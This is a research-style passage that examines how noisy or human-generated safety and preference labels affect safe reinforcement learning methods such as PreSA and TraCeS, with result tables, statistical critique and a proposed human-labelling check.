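Some of the baselines became safer when Gong and colleagues corrupted their safety labels.

| Method and task | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe segments, DroneRun | 5.97 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT, DroneRun | 3.12 | 4.00 | 2.07 | 0.76 |
| Binary Alignment, BallRun | 4.79 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Random label flips can't give a learner new information about safety, so training must vary a great deal for other reasons. The published tables of noise results don't include spreads to show how much. Given this variation, PreSA's drop from 0.44 to 0.26 on DroneRun is far too small to interpret. Its steady rise on the other three tasks is better evidence than any single comparison.

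Binary Alignment may be a special case, because its three noisy results are similar and only the clean one is far off. It labels a segment positive only if the segment is both safe and preferred, and such segments are rare on BallRun. Flipping safety labels creates many more positives, which may have stabilised training, although it is also possible that the clean run failed.

Under noise, PreSA doesn't outperform the baselines on every task, contrary to the paper's claim that it does so consistently. On DroneRun with noisy safety labels, Binary Alignment was safe and earned more reward than PreSA at all three noise levels, for example 0.26 compared with 0.14 at 30% noise.

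Low and colleagues ran a similar test on TraCeS, using 1,000 labelled trajectories per run and a cost limit of 25. They reversed prefix labels both before and during policy training.

| Task | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

They describe the method as robust to moderate noise and expect it to become more cautious as its estimates become less certain. AntRun and CarRun follow this pattern up to 10% noise, with lower costs and lower rewards. Hopper exceeds the limit at every noise level, but its results vary so much between runs (a standard deviation of 55.2 at 20%) that the size of the effect is unclear.

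These flips also differ from human mistakes. In an episode with 50 prefix labels, 10% noise reverses about five of them. In many episodes, the labels will then switch from unsafe back to safe, which never happens when they are correct. A person who had just labeled a prefix unsafe would be unlikely to label a longer one safe. TraCeS can't fit such reversals because its estimated probability of no violation never rises during an episode, and this may protect it from some of the noise.

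### Equal error rates, different errors

Human labellers probably make more mistakes on trajectories that are hard to judge. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 trajectories and κ = 20. Of these trajectories, 400 have a cost of 5, 100 have a cost of 18, 100 have a cost of 23 and 400 have a cost of 80. A perfect labeller would mark 500 as safe. Each of the three imperfect labellers below makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%.

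| Labeller | Where the mistakes are | Average cost of "safe" trajectories | Share labelled safe at a cost of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Nowhere | 7.6 | 0% |
| Uniform | 10% of every group | 13.7 | 10% |
| Unsure near the limit | Half of those at 18 and 23 | 8.1 | 50% |
| Lenient | All of those at 23 | 10.2 | 100% |

The uniform labeller is the worst for a method that imitates the trajectories labelled "safe", because 40 of them have a cost of 80. The unsure labeller does almost no harm, because all its mistakes are on trajectories close to the cost limit.

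For a method that tries to find the limit itself, as TraCeS does, however, the lenient labeller does more harm than the uniform one. The uniform labeller still rejects 90% of the trajectories with a cost of 23, so the method can recover the correct limit with enough labels. The lenient labeller has moved the limit above 23, and more labels from the same person would not correct it. Uniform flips can therefore make a method look either more fragile or more robust than it would be with human labels.

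Errors also depend on what the labeller can see. In DSRL's velocity tasks, a viewer would have to judge by eye whether the robot was over the speed limit. Someone who doesn't notice speeding in one clip will probably miss it in the next hundred. If speeding makes up a tenth of all violations, the overall error rate stays below 10% even though every speeding violation is mislabelled, and the policy learns that speeding is acceptable. With independent flips, most of the labels on similar clips are still correct and outweigh the wrong ones in training.

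Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared such errors at equal rates, but only in preference labels. They trained simulated robots with RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the final return when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Task | Uniform errors | Errors on similar pairs | Errors where predicted returns are close |
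|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 |

Clustered errors reduced performance more than uniform ones on two robots and less on the third. The standard deviations range from 83 to 228, so only the largest differences are meaningful. The errors in the last column fall on "close" pairs, those on which the learner's current reward model is least certain, so the affected pairs change as the model changes. RIME looks for labels that contradict the model's predictions, but a wrong label on a pair that the model rates as nearly equal barely contradicts them. Algorithms without any filter often did better than RIME.

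To get more natural errors, Li, Kethireddy and Das had a small vision-language model compare images of a pole balancing on a cart, and it chose wrongly 45.8% of the time. The resulting policy still had a return of about −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate, because most of the model's mistakes involved similar images. Neither kind of label produced a working policy on a harder task with a robot arm and a football, where the goal sometimes hid the ball.

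Errors on similar pairs are often harmless for preferences, since the two segments have nearly the same value anyway. Safety labels are less forgiving because they define a limit, and a consistent error at the limit changes it. An experimenter could simulate such a labeller with

P(σ is labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[C(σ) − κ_h] / s))

where κ_h is the labeller's own limit and s is how vague it is. With κ_h = 22 and s = 2, a trajectory with a cost of 18 has a 12% chance of an unsafe label, one with a cost of 23 has a 62% chance, and one with a cost of 80 is certain to get one. Drawing a single κ_h for each simulated person makes the errors persist across similar trajectories. Simulating someone who overlooks a particular kind of violation is harder, because DSRL's cost array doesn't record the kind.

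### Human safety labels in two small studies

Gong and colleagues collected human labels for two driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. They trained a group of policies with different cost functions, saved versions from various stages of training, and drew pairs of segments from the drives these versions produced. Labellers gave preferences about progress, safety labels, and overall preferences that took both into account. They did each type of labelling in a separate run, with the clips in a new random order. People then judged the finished policies without knowing which method had produced each drive.

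The completion scores below are relative to PreSA and averaged over the two tasks.

| Training | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn | Average | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA, separate labels | 87% | 83% | 85% | 1.00 |
| CPL, overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% | 0.91 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 70% | 55% | 63% | 0.87 |

The evaluation ran each method for 10 drives per task with each of three seeds, or 30 drives per task. That is too few to estimate a safety rate precisely. If 26 of the 30 are safe, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 95%. Even with both tasks pooled, PreSA's lead of 8 points over CPL has an interval from about −6 to 22 points. Reliably detecting a true difference between 85% and 77% would take around 370 drives per method. PreSA's lead over Safe RLHF is large enough to detect with 60 drives per method if the drives are independent, but they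 aren't fully independent because each set of 30 came from only three training runs.

The 55% is also odd, because thirty yes-or-no judgments can give 53% or 57% but not 55%. The evaluators must have used a different number of drives or a different kind of score for that entry.

The study shows that PreSA can learn from human labels. These tasks had no true cost from which to compute labels, so the study couldn't measure how closely computed labels resemble human ones.

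Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with a single annotator, who watched the running robot HalfCheetah and rejected any trajectory in which it fell within 150 steps. They switched off the reward, so the policy learned only from these labels. Each of the three runs used 100 labelled trajectories. The annotator then judged 10 new trajectories per run without knowing which method had produced them.

The agent stayed upright in 66.7% of trajectories with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF, and 33.3% with the simpler baseline from the other tests. The published means and standard deviations fit only one set of success counts for each method, with each run scored out of ten: 5, 6 and 9 for TraCeS; 4, 5 and 6 for RLSF; and 1, 2 and 7 for the baseline. The baseline's best run therefore beat two of the three TraCeS runs.

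A fall is also among the easiest violations to see. The annotator didn't have to estimate an accumulated cost or decide whether it slightly exceeded a limit, so the study doesn't include the borderline cases where human and computed labels are most likely to differ.

### Human and computed preferences on the same tasks

Larger datasets pair human preferences with computed ones, but they contain no safety labels. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips from existing offline datasets. The workers saw five examples with explanations, and the researchers discarded labels from anyone who did too poorly on clips that experts had already labelled. On a left-turn driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

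That figure measures agreement between people. Yuan and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found high disagreement between human and computed labels. The two findings can both be true, because people given the same instructions may agree with one another and still differ from a reward function.

The table gives average scores for policies trained on each kind of label, using a plain neural-network reward model and two common offline algorithms, IQL and TD3BC.

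| Tasks | True reward | Computed preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (9), IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| The same tasks, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| D4RL ant in a maze (6), IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| D4RL robot hand (9), IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (3), IQL, success rate in % | 70 | 63 | 71 |

With IQL, human and computed preferences led to similar averages on most D4RL tasks. This is weak evidence that the labels were similar, since some of D4RL's walking datasets produce good policies even with constant rewards. With TD3BC, the two kinds of preferences led to scores 23 points apart on the same recordings. Individual results were even less stable. On one hopper dataset, human labels raised IQL's score from 70.1 to 87.1 with the plain reward model but lowered it from 64.4 to 22.7 with a transformer.

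Human labels did better than computed labels on the driving tasks, mainly because of the left turn, where 70% of drives succeeded with human labels and 52% with computed ones. The computed labels came from a reward with eight parts, including penalties of 40 for a collision and 0.3 for each step. People could weigh progress against safety themselves instead of using preset weights. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the policy trained on human labels waits behind a stopped car, while the policy trained on the true reward drives into it.

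Human labels also did better than computed ones in all five Atari games tested, although the gap was tiny in three. In Breakout, the score was 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with computed ones. Points are rare in short clips of that game, so many computed comparisons may be ties, whereas a person can see which player is about to miss the ball.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argue that people judge a clip mostly by a few striking moments rather than weighing every step equally. Their reward model learns a weight for each step and takes earlier steps into account. On four ant-maze datasets with real human preferences, it led to an average score of 49.4, compared with 20.2 for a standard model that gives each step's reward equal weight and 58.8 for the true reward. If they are right, computed labels favour the standard model, because the script that produces them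 also adds up rewards with equal weight.

But the standard model did much better in *Uni-RLHF*, averaging 51.7 on the same four datasets, also with IQL and human preferences. The two groups had different labellers and code, and either could account for the 30-point gap. The effect of unequal weights is therefore less certain than Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests.

### A minimal human check

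A study of synthetic safety labels could include a useful human comparison for about a day of labelling per task.

1. Choose a task on which the labels clearly matter, such as DroneCircle, and draw 500 pairs of segments. DSRL stores sensor readings and no video, so tasks with random layouts may need new recordings.
2. Collect safety labels and preferences in separate sessions. At ten seconds per segment and twenty per pair, one person needs slightly under three hours for each.
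3. Show 100 of the segments twice, and give 200 to a second person. If labellers contradict themselves, the limit is vague. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, they are probably using different limits.
4. Compare the human safety labels with the computed ones, separately for safe and unsafe segments and for segments near the limit and far from it. With 200 segments in a group, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of about 6 points either way.
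5. Estimate κ_h and s from the human labels, scaled to the length of a segment, and use them to add realistic errors to all 20,000 computed labels. Train on these, and also on labels with the same number of uniform flips.
6. Train on the human labels and on the computed labels for the same 500 pairs, with at least five seeds each. Clean labels for 500 pairs were enough for PreSA to reach a reward of 0.51 and a cost of 0.93 on DroneCircle. Score both policies with the simulator's true cost, and report the raw cost as well, because the labellers' limit may differ from κ.
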